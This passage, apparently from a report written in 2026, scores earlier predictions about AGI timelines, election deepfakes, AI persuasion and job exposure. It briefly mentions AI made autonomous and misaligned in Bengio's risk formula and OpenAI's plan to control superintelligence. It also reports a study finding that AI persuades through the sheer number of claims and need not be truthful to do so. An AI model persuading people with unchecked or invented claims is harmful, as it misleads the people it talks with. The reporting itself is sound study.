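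AI progress did not slow in 2025 by either the ECI or METR's time horizon. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened in the 18 months up to October 2026 and found that most people other than the heads of AI companies had expected less progress. The later dates forecast in 2025 therefore reflect disappointment with particular models and are poor evidence that progress slowed. They may have been more reasonable for the stronger question, which requires a robot to build the car, than for AI in general, since neither the ECI nor METR measures robots.

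The wording of the criteria also partly explains why forecasts on the weaker question missed. GPT-4 scored 700 on SAT Math, far above the required score of about 600, but outsiders could not check whether its undisclosed training data included fewer than ten SAT exams. GPT-4.5 passed a Turing test in 2025, but the criteria require a system to pass "reliably", and one success does not show that. Companies also have little commercial reason to train a chatbot to hide that it is an AI.

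The most awkward requirement is Montezuma's Revenge, a 1980s video game that the system has to learn within 100 hours of play. A company gains almost nothing by teaching its best language model to play it. On the play-money betting site Manifold, one user bet against *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* partly for this reason and partly because a single unified system had to meet every requirement. A laboratory could have settled the Metaculus question by credibly stating that its model met the list, but the question was still open in October 2026.

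This limits what we can conclude about AI from the missed forecast. By the end of 2025, a leading model could probably have met most of the criteria, or come close, if someone had built it for that purpose. The forecasters are still responsible for the error, since they could all read the criteria before submitting a date.

The probability on past dates in October 2026 may have the same cause. Under the rules, the answer is the day developers first described the system publicly, even if the judges accept it only later. Some forecasters may have thought that an existing model already qualified. Others may have forgotten to update an old forecast, a common problem according to a comment on *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?*.

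### How much a median commits a crowd to

A median of January 2026 means the system is as likely to arrive before then as it is to arrive later or never. The Decoder's headline said Metaculus predicted human-like AI by 2026, but the forecast gave only even odds that a system would be able to do four tasks by then. Max Tegmark cited 2026 as a forecast for AGI, which matched the date for the weaker question, but his institute's definition of AGI was far closer to the stronger one.

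The quartiles give a better idea of what the crowd believed than the median alone. In December 2024 the median for the stronger question was 2032, according to a stored copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*. The middle half of the probability ran from July 2027 to April 2043, a range of almost sixteen years. The crowd also put 2.7 percent on dates after 2199.

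Medians also can't be subtracted from one another. In March 2023 a commenter on Chris_Leong's post noticed that the Metaculus forecast for the time between weakly general AI and superintelligence was only 42.6 months, although the median dates for weakly general AI and the stronger kind of AGI were about eight years apart. The forecasts looked inconsistent because superintelligence should not come before the stronger kind of AGI.

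The gap between the median dates for two events can differ from the median time between them. For example, suppose there are three equally likely futures, in which weak AGI arrives in 2026, 2027 or 2034 and the stronger kind arrives in 2027, 2035 or 2036 respectively. The median dates are 2027 and 2035, eight years apart. But the gaps within the three futures are one, eight and two years, so the median gap is two. Different people also answer each question. In October 2026, about 1,800 people had forecast the weaker question and 1,900 the stronger one, but only 357 had forecast the time from weak AGI to superintelligence.

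The number of forecasters on the weaker question also grew, from about 20 at the beginning to 747 in spring 2023 and 1,581 by the end of 2024. A median can fall without anybody changing their mind if newcomers expect AGI sooner than existing forecasters do. 80,000 Hours suspects that the forecasters are unusually interested in AI, which would make the predicted dates earlier. Hadshar's figures come from a 2022 tournament in which experienced forecasters gave a much later date for a similar list of tasks.

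A median of January 2026, just outside the scoring window, implies nearly even odds of arrival within it. On 24 March 2023 Chris_Leong had put the median a little over two years away, which is inside the window. As a predicted date, the weaker median was too early. It did less badly as a statement of even odds, because an event with even odds fails to happen half the time. A sceptic who gave the same event a 10 percent chance would have put 90 percent on what happened, compared with the crowd's 50, so the outcome favours the sceptic by a factor of 1.8. That is modest evidence from a single question, and it would take several such misses to show that the crowd was consistently too optimistic about AI.

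The October 2031 median for the stronger definition of AGI is *not scorable*, because that date is still ahead and nobody who gave it was committed to AGI by 2025. It also changed less than the other forecast from spring 2023. The crowd's forecasts for the arrival of the first general AI differed by less than a year between the release of GPT-4 and that of GPT-6 Astra three and a half years later.

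## Dates that scientists and company leaders gave

In the fifteen months after GPT-4, well-known scientists and company leaders made dated predictions about AI under their own names, often defining what they were predicting. Most of the dates fall in 2027 or later, so those predictions can't be scored yet. Of the few that came due by December 2025, the boldest were wrong, and the one that most clearly came true relied on a low bar for human-level AI.

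### What each of them said

Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, gave at least three estimates that year of how soon advanced AI might arrive. *A brief collection of Hinton's recent comments on AGI risk* quotes two of them. In a CBS interview in March he said general-purpose AI might be "20 years or less" away, and in a tweet on 3 May he gave 5 to 20 years for AI smarter than people. Musto reported for Fox News that Hinton also told NPR that AGI was "maybe only five years away".

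In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, published in June 2023, Yoshua Bengio gave a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 20 years for superhuman AI. In July he told US senators, in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, that human-level AI could plausibly take from a few years to a couple of decades. Soon afterwards, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he gave 5 to 20 years for human-level AI with 90 percent confidence.

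In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman and two co-founders called it "conceivable" that AI would exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever wrote that superintelligence, a level well beyond AGI, "could arrive this decade". Anthropic gave dates in a document for investors, which AIwire described in *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (2023), based on a TechCrunch report. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave other dates on the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2023.

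When Max Tegmark spoke to Albergotti that September, he repeated dates that other people had given. In an April 2024 interview, Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than humans by 2025 (Morris 2024, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*). Two months later, Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness*, the fullest argument for AGI by 2027.

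In the table, *not yet due* marks a claim that can't be scored only because its date falls after December 2025.

| Who and when | What would arrive | Date or range | Stated confidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, March 2023 | General-purpose AI | By 2043 | "May be"; would not rule out five years | Not yet due |
| Hinton, May 2023 | AI smarter than people | 2028–2043 | "Without much confidence" | Not yet due |
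| Hinton to NPR, 2023 | AI that can learn any intellectual task a human can | About 2028 | "Maybe" | Not yet due |
| Bengio, June 2023 | AI that outperforms people on a vast array of tasks | 2028–2043 | 95 percent | Not yet due |
| Bengio, after July 2023 | AI that matches or beats people on most cognitive tasks | 2028–2043 | 90 percent | Not yet due |
| Anthropic, April 2023 | A model ten times as powerful as current ones | About October 2024 | A plan | Too fast, by training compute |
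| Anthropic, April 2023 | A lead that nobody can close | After the models of 2025–26 | A belief | Not yet due |
| OpenAI, May 2023 | AI above expert level in most fields | By May 2033 | "Conceivable" | Not yet due |
| OpenAI, July 2023 | Superintelligence | By about 2030 | "Could" | Not yet due |
| OpenAI, July 2023 | A way to control superintelligence | By July 2027 | A goal, "not guaranteed" | Not yet due |
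| Amodei, August 2023 | AI that seems well educated in an hour's talk | August 2025 to August 2026 | "Could" | Borne out |
| Amodei, August 2023 | AI that could enable large-scale bioterrorism | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | "Could be 50-50" | Not scorable |
| Tegmark's colleagues, September 2023 | AGI, undefined | September 2024 to September 2025 | Second-hand | Too fast |
| Tegmark citing a forecast, September 2023 | AGI, undefined | 2026 | Said he did not know himself | Not yet due |
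| Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human | End of 2025 | "Probably" | Too fast |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | AI that can do an AI researcher's job | 2027 | "Strikingly plausible" | Not yet due |

### Five to twenty years

A range this wide may sound like a refusal to predict, but Bengio's version committed him to something. A 95 percent interval leaves 5 percent for everything outside it, so he gave superhuman AI at most a 5 percent chance of arriving before mid-2028. If he thought in ratios, with half the time as likely as double, the middle of his range is the geometric mean:

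√(5 × 20) = 10 years

That points to mid-2033, later than the October 2031 date that Metaculus forecasters gave in spring 2023 for their stronger question. One of the most alarmed scientists of 2023 correctly thought that superhuman AI was very unlikely by 2025.

He had not calculated the range from a trend, and small differences between his statements suggest it was a rough personal judgment. They moved from superhuman to human-level AI and from 95 to 90 percent. He had previously expected superhuman AI to take 20 to 100 years. When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for failures and found some, but within a month or two it had impressed him. GPT-4 then reasoned better, though as far as he could tell OpenAI had changed little except the scale and the data.

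Hinton's reasons for expecting machines to overtake people are even less useful for predicting when. He argued that GPT-4 knew perhaps a thousand times as much as any person, although it had only about one trillion connections, a hundredth as many as the brain. Digital models can also share what they learn in a way that people can't. Ten thousand copies can each study different data and then average the changes to their connections, so that every copy learns what one has learned. If he is right, machines will probably overtake people eventually, but his argument would hold equally well if that took 50 years. Hinton himself put GPT-4's reasoning at an IQ of 80 or 90.

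For Bengio's purposes a rough date was enough. In the FAQ he asks readers to estimate the risk of catastrophe from four probabilities:

risk = P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D))

In the formula, A is the probability that within ten years people will know how to build superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford. B is the probability that someone deliberately gives it a catastrophic goal, C that someone makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, and D that existing defences hold anyway. With illustrative values of 50, 20, 30 and 80 percent, the risk is 4.4 percent. If A is only 10 percent, the risk is 0.9 percent, which is still large for a catastrophe. Someone who used this formula could therefore think superhuman AI unlikely within ten years and still want governments to act at once.

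Bengio made a more informative prediction about what was missing. He told the senators that he and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him and Hinton, thought AI still lacked parts of reasoning, while Hinton thought researchers probably already had the necessary ingredients. Bengio suspected that a breakthrough on those parts was close. In the FAQ, he said a likely route was to keep the existing kind of large network and train it to reason, stay coherent and imagine plans. His prediction proved correct when OpenAI released o1-preview fourteen months after his testimony, although the model used reinforcement learning rather than the method he had been developing, and he had said only that a breakthrough "could" be near.

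(He told the senators that LeCun shared his range of a few years to a couple of decades. That is Bengio's account of a colleague's view, so the table leaves it out.)

### An hour's conversation

Amodei told Patel he thought that within two or three years, someone might talk to a model for an hour and find it "basically like a generally well educated human". He saw a deliberate slowdown, by the companies or by governments, as the main thing that could prevent this.

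GPT-4.5 passed a Turing test in 2025, and GPT-5, released two years after the interview, earned full marks for reading, writing and mathematics on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale. Nobody seems to have run the exact test Amodei described, so the verdict that his prediction was *borne out* is only moderately firm.

GPT-5 scored 57 out of 100 on that scale, even though the scale also uses a well-educated adult as its standard. The two results are compatible because an hour's conversation is unlikely to reveal that a model will have forgotten everything by the next day, while a test of long-term memory is designed to detect this. A reader who knew only that human-level AI was "two or three years" away could easily have missed how much the prediction depended on the conversation lasting an hour.

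Amodei cautioned that a model that passed might still be unable to take over AI research or change the economy. One reason was that being better than the average person at every task is not enough to speed up the thousand best experts, which is what a research laboratory needs. The other was the friction of working out how to fit a chatbot into a company's procedures. He rejected the idea that intelligence is a single scale on which the village idiot and Einstein are close together, because models were reaching the human range at very different times for different skills. In 2023 they were already close to superhuman at writing a page without the letter E but were only beginning to prove simple theorems.

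Amodei's best prediction was about how models would learn to keep their train of thought on long tasks. When Patel asked whether they would, Amodei said it depended on reinforcement learning on longer tasks, which he did not expect to need much additional compute. Developers did achieve this through reinforcement learning. At first it used little compute compared with pre-training, but by an estimate that Epoch AI cites, this did not last long.

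His claim about biological weapons is harder to assess. He had told the Senate that models might enable large-scale attacks within two or three years. He told Patel that the danger lay in steps missing from textbooks, such as working out why a laboratory procedure failed. Models could sometimes supply those steps but still invented facts, which he called "the thing that's keeping us safe". He put the chance of a real problem at perhaps 50-50. The absence of an attack is weak evidence about whether a model could have helped with one, and even odds on a single event would be hard to refute anyway.

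### AGI next year

In April 2024, Elon Musk told Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year", meaning 2025. In another part of the interview, which HeraldLIVE (2024) quotes, he defined AGI as AI smarter than the smartest human and said he expected it "next year, within two years", which would be by April 2026.

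Neither date proved correct. GPT-5 scored well below an ordinary educated adult on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, and Musk's standard was the smartest person alive. In March 2026, a few weeks before the later deadline, the best model scored 0.5 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark whose environments people can solve completely.

Musk thought hardware was the obstacle. He said that a shortage of advanced chips had slowed the training of Grok 2 and that electricity was becoming the next limit. His company xAI then got the hardware and, by Epoch's estimate, trained Grok 3 with about 22 times GPT-4's compute. Grok 3 was competitive but fell far short of what he had promised. His definition of AGI was also much stricter than in his lawsuit of the same year, in which he alleged that OpenAI had already reached AGI with GPT-4.

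Tegmark's use of the term "AGI" shifted within a single interview. He said that most experts had recently thought AGI that could master language well enough to fool a human was decades away, "and then GPT-4 gave us that". A moment later he described AGI as still to come, predicted for 2026. He said company leaders and leading researchers had moved their estimates from decades to "two years from now, one year from now", while he was "very humble" about not knowing.

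If those leaders meant AGI as Tegmark's institute defines it, a system that competes with the best humans at almost any task, they were *too fast*. The evidence is second-hand, like Siqi Chen's rumour about GPT-5, and anyone who tells a campaigner in conversation that AGI might be a year away may not be giving a best guess. Tegmark's report still shows how soon insiders were saying in private that AGI might arrive. The two statements OpenAI published that spring and summer gave much later dates, 2033 and the end of the decade.

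### OpenAI's four-year goal

OpenAI's Superalignment announcement gave only a vague date, "this decade", but its plans implied more about the pace of progress. OpenAI set up a team to work out, within four years, how to keep AI systems much smarter than people under control, and promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured so far. The team planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" first, then run it on vast amounts of compute to do the rest of the work.

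This plan required the automated researcher well before July 2027, to leave enough time to check its work. So OpenAI's timetable made sense only if AI could do human-level research by about 2026, at least in this field. Leike and Sutskever called the goal incredibly ambitious and did not promise to reach it. In a footnote, they said they were very uncertain about the speed of progress and had chosen superintelligence as the target because it was the harder problem. The goal is therefore poor evidence of what they thought most likely, though they evidently considered the timetable possible.

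Sutskever left before the team's work was finished. About a year later, he and his colleagues had raised a billion dollars for their own company, according to ADM+S's *What is AI superintelligence?*. The announcement names only one other team member, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who is listed as a contributor.

### Counting orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner supported his predicted date with arithmetic that others could check. He compared GPT-2, from 2019, to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary-school pupil and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, according to Rose-Hulman's *Situational Awareness Chpt 1* (2024). The progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4 had taken four years. He argued that a second jump of the same size was likely by 2027 and would produce a system able to do the work of an AI researcher.

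His unit is the order of magnitude, or OOM, which means a factor of ten. The abstract in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024) gives his rates. Training compute grows by about half an OOM a year. Better algorithms add another half, because each year developers need less compute for the same result. Together they give what he calls effective compute:

growth in effective compute = 10^((0.5 + 0.5) × t)

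Here t is time in years, which is 4.8 from GPT-4's release to the end of 2027, so effective compute grows by nearly five orders of magnitude, about 60,000-fold. Dubach also puts the total at roughly five orders of magnitude in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*.

The third part of the argument is "unhobbling", Aschenbrenner's word for removing whatever stops a model from using abilities it already has. His examples include training on human feedback, letting the model write out its reasoning, and giving it tools and software. He expected this to turn chatbots into agents, and he counted it separately from the five orders of magnitude.

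By his formula, compute should have grown by 1.4 OOMs, or 25-fold, by the end of 2025, after 2.8 years. Grok-3 had reached 22-fold by February 2025, well above the formula's nine-fold for that month. The end-of-2025 marker was *borne out*, but only just, and only because of one company, xAI. OpenAI's largest release, GPT-4.5, used about three times GPT-4's compute, and GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5.

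The rate for algorithms is harder to verify. Half an OOM a year means the compute needed for a given result halves about every seven months. The study behind Ethan Mollick's popular claim put the halving time between 5 and 14 months, so Aschenbrenner's figure is reasonable but far from certain. Algorithms would contribute 1.2 OOMs by the end of 2027 at the slow end of that range and 3.5 at the fast end. The total would then be between 3.6 and 5.9 OOMs, which is too wide a range to support a particular year.

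Unhobbling brought larger gains than anyone could have shown in June 2024. OpenAI released its first reasoning model three months later, and Epoch estimates that the new methods gave the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. That is one order of magnitude, or two years of growth in compute by Aschenbrenner's count. The move from chatbot to agent also began on schedule. GPT-4's 50% time horizon was three and a half minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5's, in November 2025, was more than five hours.

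Aschenbrenner's argument depended on unhobbling more than it may have seemed to. OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT, so the first jump, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, took about four orders of magnitude of raw compute in four years. He assumed only half that rate for the second jump. Someone who doubted in 2024 that new methods would make up the difference had good reason to doubt that the second jump would match the first, and was wrong mainly because reasoning models arrived.

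The pace held through 2025. On METR's original tasks, the horizon doubled slightly faster between GPT-4 and GPT-5 than between GPT-3 and GPT-4. This doesn't establish whether five OOMs will be enough for AGI, a question on which Aschenbrenner relied on the comparison with schoolchildren. That comparison fits language models badly, as GPT-4's uneven exam results had shown. Preschoolers can form lasting memories, but GPT-5 still scored zero for storing long-term memories, more than halfway through the period in which he expected the second jump.

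On the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4, which came out 29 months earlier. By crude extrapolation, the remaining 43 points would take another three and a half years, until early 2029. The rate may not stay steady, and most of the missing points are for abilities that barely improved. But progress after GPT-5 would have to be considerably faster than it was between GPT-4 and GPT-5 to meet Aschenbrenner's date by this definition, which differs from his own.

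### Who gained from short dates

Aschenbrenner had money at stake. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, by his account because he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document, which the company regarded as a leak. He then launched an AGI investment fund alongside his essay *Situational Awareness*, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. In the essay, published on his own website, he complained that "virtually nobody is pricing in what's coming in AI". A fund manager with his portfolio would want investors to believe that.

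Anthropic used its April 2023 document to seek $5 billion from investors over two years. The company planned to spend a billion dollars building a model called Claude-Next within 18 months, and said it would be ten times as powerful as existing AI. Anthropic also gave investors a reason to act quickly, telling them that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch.

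If "powerful" refers to training compute, the model did not come on time. By a speculative estimate, Anthropic had reached only about seven times GPT-4's compute by May 2025, with Claude Opus 4. If "powerful" refers to ability, "ten times" has no agreed meaning. It is too early to judge the claim about an unbeatable lead, but the early signs are against it, since the top place on Epoch's index passed repeatedly between companies in the year and a half before GPT-5. By May 2026, Anthropic's growth had left OpenAI "playing catch-up" despite OpenAI's early lead, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

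OpenAI's fundraising in March 2026 put it on course for a valuation of $852 billion, and SpaceX's value rose to $1.25 trillion after it merged with xAI, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. Anthropic was worth about $380 billion that April and was reportedly preparing to go public, according to Nolan (2026) in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*.

People who think AGI is close are more likely to found an AI company or an AGI fund, so their belief may have come before their financial interest in short dates. That interest does not show that anyone was lying. Hinton had just left his job at Google and Bengio was a university professor, yet both thought five years was possible, as the early end of a wide range. Musk, who was building his own AI company, gave an even shorter wait as his best guess.

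### What they said later

Bengio's later remarks are compatible with his original range of 2028 to 2043. In October 2025 he expected major risks from AI in five to ten years, possibly sooner, according to Fortune (2025). He had founded LawZero, a non-profit to build safer AI, with $30 million that June, so by then he too had an organisation that depended on people taking the risk seriously. Business Today's *Human-Level AI In Just 5 Years?* (2026) reported that in January 2026 he described outcomes ranging from AI that performs most human tasks within five years to much slower progress if the technology meets unseen limits.

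Altman wrote in 2024 that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. Two or three thousand days from then would be about 2030 or 2032. This was slightly later than OpenAI's earlier estimate of "this decade", or at least allowed more time.

Amodei returned to Patel's programme in early 2026. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he says that the technology has advanced about as he expected, with "plus or minus a year or two here and there". He says models had gone from the level of a smart high-school student to that of a smart college student and were beginning to do professional work, though he admits he would not have predicted how far ahead programming would be. His account of the general direction is fair, but in 2023 he had spoken of two or three years, and a margin of a year or two makes so short a forecast hard to prove wrong.

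Amodei also defended a newer prediction to Patel. He recalled saying in 2025 that AI would be writing 90 percent of the lines of code within three to six months, and said this had happened "at least at some places", including Anthropic. As a prediction about programming in general it was *too fast*, since he claimed success only for some companies. Amodei said people had misread the prediction. A model that writes 90 percent of the lines has not done 90 percent of an engineer's work, and even doing 90 percent of the work would not mean companies needed 90 percent fewer engineers.

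Patel was not satisfied, because he saw no flood of new software and thought "diffusion", the time a technology takes to spread through the economy, had become an excuse. He argued that businesses ought to find an AI easier to take on than a new employee, since it can read a company's entire message history in minutes and a firm can hire a thousand copies of a proven one. If businesses still pay people more than $50 trillion a year in wages, he reasoned, the models must lack something that people have. Amodei replied that large companies have to go through legal checks and security permissions, and that they adopt even a simple programming tool many months after start-ups do. He cited Anthropic's revenue, which had grown roughly tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025.

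Both explanations are probably partly right. Amodei had predicted the friction in 2023, before there was anything to excuse, and fast revenue growth is hard to explain if the models are not useful. But neither point explains why OpenAI's own agents, in October 2026, finished fewer than half of the two- to four-hour research tasks on their own, even though the company had a strong reason to remove the friction.

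By then Amodei put the chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90 percent. He attributed about half of the remaining 10 percent to possible disruptions such as an invasion of Taiwan, and the rest to uncertainty about work whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He expected AI to handle programming from start to finish within one or two years.

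## The social harms the pause letter warned of

The scientists and company leaders mostly predicted what AI would be able to do and when. In its pause letter, the Future of Life Institute also raised possible harms to society. It asked whether people should let machines "flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth", whether they should automate all jobs, and whether they should build minds that might replace humans and cause them to lose control of civilisation. By December 2025, AI could change people's political views in conversation and speed up a wide range of office work, but researchers had found no election result changed by AI and no economy-wide loss of jobs.

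### What can be scored

Each of these warnings is an undated question beginning "Should we". A year later, Aguirre wrote of an explosion in misinformation and of automation "condemning millions to economic disempowerment", but he listed these as risks and gave no dates either. The warnings are therefore *not scorable*. Someone who expected mass unemployment in 2035 and someone who never expected it would both have predicted an ordinary labour market in 2025.

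Warnings can also prompt precautions that prevent the predicted harm. Late in the 2024 US campaign, for example, Google and OpenAI stopped their chatbots from answering questions about the election. If AI did little damage in that election, such precautions may be part of the reason.

Two narrower claims can be tested. The first is that AI has, or will soon have, the ability each warning depends on, such as writing persuasive propaganda. Experiments can show whether it had that ability by the end of 2025. The second is that the harm itself would occur within a year or two, which some people expected and, for elections, publicly predicted.

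### AI content in the 2024 elections

More than two billion people voted in 2024, which made it a good year to test those expectations. *Don't Panic Yet*, a report for the Knight First Amendment Institute, quotes a 2023 prediction of a "tech-enabled Armageddon". It concludes that other factors, such as politicians' willingness to lie, largely overshadowed AI's influence on national elections.

*We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, written by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, examined every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI-made political content from that year's elections. It found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. For example, a Californian candidate with laryngitis had used a clone of his own voice to read out typed messages, and Venezuelan journalists had used AI presenters to avoid government retaliation.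 Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that content similar to each of the other 39 would have cost at most a few hundred dollars to make without AI, using actors or photo editors. WIRED had listed one video by mistake, because it showed a hired actor.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that making propaganda cheaper to produce changes little, because the hard part is getting it in front of people, and the falsehoods people accept mostly fit what they already believe. In the best-known case, which supports their argument, a robocall in January 2024 used a fake Joe Biden voice to tell people not to vote in New Hampshire's primary. The street magician who made the audio said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact, but a voice impersonator could have recorded the same message.

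The count includes only content that somebody noticed and recognised as AI-made. Text is probably the largest gap, since readers usually can't tell whether a person wrote a comment, and even a large number of machine-written posts would add little to a list of deepfakes. Another list, by the German Marshall Fund, had 133 entries, although it covered a longer period. Kapoor and Narayanan also judged the makers' intent themselves, after predicting before the elections that AI would not cause a misinformation apocalypse, which could have biased their judgments. WIRED compiled the cases separately, which offers some protection against bias.

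Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, monitored public sources for viral AI-made falsehoods. Carter's *No Evidence That AI Misinformation Impacted UK Election Results* reports that they confirmed 16 in the British general election of July 2024 and 11 in the European elections around the same time. According to TechInformed, an earlier report by the researchers found AI interference in 19 of 112 national elections since January 2023. The US presidential campaign had far more viral cases, though still a moderate number, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

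In *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)*, Stockwell told a British parliamentary committee in January 2025 that the institute's researchers had found "no conclusive evidence" that AI meaningfully affected any election result in 2024. He said this was because AI produced little of the misleading material compared with politicians and influencers, and because people who saw deepfakes often already agreed with their message.

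Counting viral items cannot show how anyone voted. A shift of half a percentage point in a close race would not appear in these data, so they are better evidence against a large effect than against a small one. The count also leaves out harms other than changed election results. Stockwell described deepfake pornography of female politicians, voters unsure whether election material was authentic, and a candidate who received abuse after people wrongly decided he was not real.

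The predictions that AI would wreck the 2024 elections were *too fast*. The letter's warning extended beyond elections and beyond that year, and the supply of fakes kept growing. By April 2026, The American Prospect (2026) described American politics as inundated with AI deepfakes, while most state laws on deepfakes required only that political actors disclose their use of AI.

### How persuasive AI is in conversation

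Evidence about deepfakes is a poor guide to the effects of language models, which can argue with each person individually. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews experiments, published in 2025, in which AI shifted voters' views in the United States, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts. In large-scale tests, tailoring the message to the person made it little more persuasive. The assumption that AI would soon be able to produce effective propaganda was therefore *borne out* within the scoring window.

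*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, that compared AI with skilled human persuaders. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change with that of a control group, who had chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

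| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, researched them for about eight paid hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Those 43 still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

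The debaters were as persuasive as the AI only when the researchers limited it to roughly a debater's speed and length. The AI normally wrote 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. Under the limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were poor at telling which partners made things up, so an AI does not need to be truthful to persuade people.

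In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to a professional canvasser gave 7 pence more.

These are measurements of ability in unusually good conditions, because the researchers paid people to take part in conversations that typically lasted 10 to 14 minutes. Most of the effect also wore off. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was undetectable after four and a half months. What such conversations do to public opinion depends on how many people have them:

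average shift = share of people reached × effect that lasts

If a campaign drew 5 percent of voters into one such conversation, the average attitude across all voters would move by about a tenth of a point on a 100-point scale months later (0.05 × 1.9). Many conversations with the same person might have a larger effect, but Hackenburg and colleagues did not test this. They note that hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week.

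### The estimate of exposed jobs

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) was one of the studies the Future of Life Institute cited in the letter. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI. It estimated that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80 percent of American workers, and at least half the tasks of about 19 percent. It did not predict when this would happen.

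A task counted as "affected", or exposed, if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time it took without lowering the quality. This definition does not distinguish between helping a worker and replacing one. If half of someone's working time went on exposed tasks and each took half as long, the whole job would take three quarters of the time. An employer could respond by cutting a quarter of the staff, or by getting a third more work from the same people.

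The researchers used a US database of 19,265 tasks in 1,016 occupations. Human raters and GPT-4 each labelled tasks as E1 if a language model alone could halve the time, E2 if it would also need additional software, and E0 if neither would be enough. With E1 and E2 as shares of an occupation's tasks, there are three measures of exposure:

- α = E1
- β = E1 + 0.5 × E2
- ζ = E1 + E2

Human raters judged that 14 percent of tasks in the average occupation were exposed to the language model alone (α). The share rose to 46 percent when all the possible software built on the model was included (ζ), and was 30 percent when tasks that needed this software counted half (β). The 19 percent figure uses β. By the same ratings, only 3 percent of workers had more than half their tasks exposed to the model alone, compared with up to 49 percent when the software was included. Most of the estimated effect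 therefore depended on products that developers still had to build and employers still had to adopt.

The raters knew language models well but often did not know the occupations, and Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge some odd results, such as fairly high exposure for barbers. Their paper is good evidence that AI could be useful in most lines of work, but not that it could do all of anybody's job.

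### How many firms and workers used AI

Few American firms used AI at first. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) reported that 3.7 percent used it to produce goods or services in September 2023 and 5.4 percent in late February 2024. The data come from a Census Bureau survey that goes to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. Goldschlag, one of Bonney's co-authors, reported that the figure was 10 percent by September 2025.

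Firms adopted AI a little more slowly in 2024 than they had expected. Their answers early that year implied an adoption rate of about 6.6 percent by autumn, but the later growth figures in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) imply that the rate was about 5.7 percent in September. By mid-2025, adoption was in line with the plans firms had reported at the start of that year.

In November 2025 the Census Bureau began asking firms about AI use in any business function, including work such as marketing that may not count as producing goods or services. At the end of the year, 18 percent of firms reported using AI under the new question, but most of the increase came from the change in wording. Other surveys gave much higher figures because they counted workers instead of firms.

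| What the survey counted, late 2025 | Share |
|---|---|
| Firms that used AI in any business function | 18% |
| Workers who used generative AI at work | 41% |
| Workers who used it at work daily in the previous week | 12% |
| Workers at firms that used language models | 54% |
| Workers at firms that used any AI | 78% |

More than half of American firms have fewer than five employees. Firms with at least 250 employees make up less than 1 percent of firms but employ 56 percent of workers. Because these large firms are the most likely to use AI, the 18 and 78 percent figures can both be correct.

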